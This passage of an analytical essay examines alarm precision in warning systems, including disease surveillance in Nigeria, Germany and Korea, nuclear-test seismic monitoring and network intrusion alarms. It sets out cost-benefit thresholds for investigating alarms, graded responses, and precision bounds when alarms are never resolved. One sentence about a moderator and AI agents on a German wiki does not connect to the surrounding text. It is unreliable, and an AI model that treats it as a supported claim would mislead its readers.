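Disease surveillance teams search news reports, social media and phone calls for signs of an outbreak. In *Evaluation of National Event-Based Surveillance, Nigeria, 2016–2018* (2021), Beebeejaun, Elston and colleagues followed 43,631 raw signals over ten months. Staff escalated 138 of them to senior officers, who verified 63 as real events, including 25 outbreaks of Lassa fever and 13 of cholera. Only one raw signal in 693 led to a verified event, but at least 46% of the escalated signals did.

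Precision here also depends on whether raw signals or clusters are counted. Many raw signals were reports of the same outbreak, and over a longer period each cluster contained about 15 signals on average. At that rate, about one cluster in 45 would have led to a verified event.

Nearly all the raw signals came from software that searches the internet. The call centre logged only 92 signals in 20 months, but it supplied 61 of the 138 escalated signals. The records are patchy, but phone reports of an outbreak are evidently much better evidence than keywords in the news. Similarly, a moderator noticed the problem with AI agents on the German wiki.

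A team at Germany's Robert Koch Institute compared a narrow and a broad selection of sources over two weeks in which it found 20 relevant signals (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026, *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*). The narrow selection contained 15 of the signals in 1,138 articles, and the broad one contained 16 in 35,546. Finding one more signal would therefore have meant screening over 34,000 more articles.

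*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 425 events from 99,945 articles. The Korean team learned of eight of these events an average of 20 days before the World Health Organization officially listed them. The system's precision is 0.4% if every event counts, but only about one in 12,500 if just those eight count.

| System | What a person checks | What counts as correct | Precision |
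|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-test monitoring | Reviewed seismic event | Declared nuclear test | 0.0007% |
| Nuclear-test monitoring | Event that screening did not rule out | Declared nuclear test | About 0.005% |
| Germany, broad search | Article | Relevant health signal | 0.05% |
| Germany, narrow search | Article | Relevant health signal | 1.3% |
| South Korea | Article | Health event | 0.4% |
| Nigeria | Raw signal | Verified event | 0.14% |
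| Nigeria | Escalated signal | Verified event | At least 46% |
| Worked example, known behaviour | Case after both stages | Dangerous campaign | 3% |

*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) pools published figures for disease alerts and arrives at an average precision of 36%. The average deserves little weight because the individual systems range from 5.6% for Ebola alerts in Sierra Leone to 95.3% for an electronic system in Yemen, and the 95% interval for the average runs from 14% to 66%.

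A precision of 3% for network cases is therefore not unusually low for a warning system. But a network case can take hours to review, while disease teams can read a news article in seconds and escalate only a small fraction of what they read.

### When a weak alarm is worth checking

Whether a low precision is acceptable depends on what the check costs and what it could prevent. An investigation is worthwhile if

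$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the case is real, $L$ is the loss that investigating a real case would avert, and $C$ is the cost of the investigation. If each case takes two hours at $100 an hour, the smallest loss that justifies checking is:

| Kind of case | Real cases | Smallest averted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known tool | 1 in 4 | $800 |
| Known behaviour | 1 in 31 | $6,200 |
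| Wholly novel behaviour | About 1 in 280 | About $56,000 |
| Known behaviour, without the second check | 1 in 3,001 | About $600,000 |

A successful break-in at a large company could easily cost more than $600,000, so investigating even the unfiltered alarms might be worth the money in theory. The obstacle is staffing, because investigating 3,001 cases a month would take about 6,000 hours, or 38 full-time analysts. If the second check's errors are independent of the first's, it reduces the load to 31 cases and 62 hours, about 1% of the work, and still finds the same campaign.

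$L$ is the loss that the investigation prevents, which can be far smaller than the damage from the attack. OpenAI's port-sweep alarm of 27 June was correct but prevented no loss, because responders let the test continue. $L$ is also small when an alarm arrives after the data have left the network, however precise the alarm is.

Nuclear monitoring is a case where $L$ is very large. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* describes the same trade-off between the harm from missed events and the harm from false ones, and treats a single missed test as extremely serious. The data centre therefore accepts more work to avoid a miss. Villagrán and colleagues note that the centre still calculates a further screening score but doesn't use it, because the score might wrongly rule out an explosion.

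### From a private question to an accusation

The cost rule assumes that a check costs the same whether or not the alarm is real. Some responses do most of their damage when the alarm is false. If a response brings a benefit $B$ when the alarm is correct and does harm $H$ when it is false, it is justified when

$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

The following values are invented, in arbitrary units, and $B$ is 100 throughout:

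| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search records already held | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Privately ask the source's operator | 1 | 1% |
| Block the source for a day | 10 | 9% |
| Publicly accuse a state | 1,000 | 91% |

At a precision of 3%, the monitor's owner should search the records and ask the operator for an explanation, but should not yet block the source. Suppose 90% of honest operators can produce convincing evidence of a legitimate purpose, such as a contract for a security test, but only 30% of dishonest ones can. A dishonest operator is then seven times as likely to fail to produce it, so a failure raises the probability that the operator is dishonest from 3% to 19%, which justifies a temporary block. Convincing evidence lowers the probability to about 1%.

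Asking may warn a guilty operator. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes another intermediate response, waiting for more evidence, but in a three-day campaign, waiting a day uses up a third of the time available.

An alarm's precision is the probability that the activity it flagged was dangerous. Accusing a state of concealment involves two more claims, that the state was responsible for the activity and that it knew about it and hid it. If the first claim has a probability of 90%, the second 80% given the first, and the third 70% given both, the whole accusation has a probability of only about 50%.

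A recent dispute shows how hard such an accusation is to settle. In February 2026, the United States publicly accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that a US official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75. China denied the claim, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). CTBTO at first found nothing consistent with a nuclear test. After the US gave an exact time, CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but said it could not confidently determine their cause from its data alone. The United States may have other evidence, but the seismic record alone would more easily justify a private request for an explanation than a public accusation.

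### Alarms that nobody resolves

The methods for investigating a disputed event become available only when the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it. Until then, nobody can count the 2020 alarm as either true or false. If most small events stay unresolved like this, the precision of alarms about small explosions is unknown and would remain so even with a better detector.

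The same problem can be expressed as a range. If a system raises $A$ alarms, investigators resolve $R$ of them, and $V$ turn out to be real, then precision lies somewhere between

$$\frac{V}{A} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{V + (A - R)}{A}$$

In Nigeria, staff escalated 138 signals but recorded a follow-up for only 72, of which 63 proved real. Precision is 46% if the other 66 were all false and 93% if they were all real. Counting only the 72 gives 88%, which is too high if staff tended to follow up the most convincing signals. Beebeejaun and colleagues found that the people who escalated signals did not consistently hear the outcome, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

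Network teams have the same gap. At NCSA, nobody could establish the cause of 24% of the alerts.

Resolving a random sample of alarms is better than resolving only the convenient ones. Suppose the monitor in the worked example raises 42 alarms in a month and analysts fully investigate 20 chosen at random. If six are real, the estimated precision is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. Several months of sampling would narrow that interval, though alarms from the same campaign would add less information than unrelated ones.

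Sampling works poorly when precision is very low. In the search for wholly novel behaviour, where 0.5% of alarms are correct, a random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing no correct alarm. The team could not then tell a detector that finds one real campaign in every few hundred cases from one that finds none. A red team could stage campaigns to measure the detection rate, but only for behaviour it had thought of.
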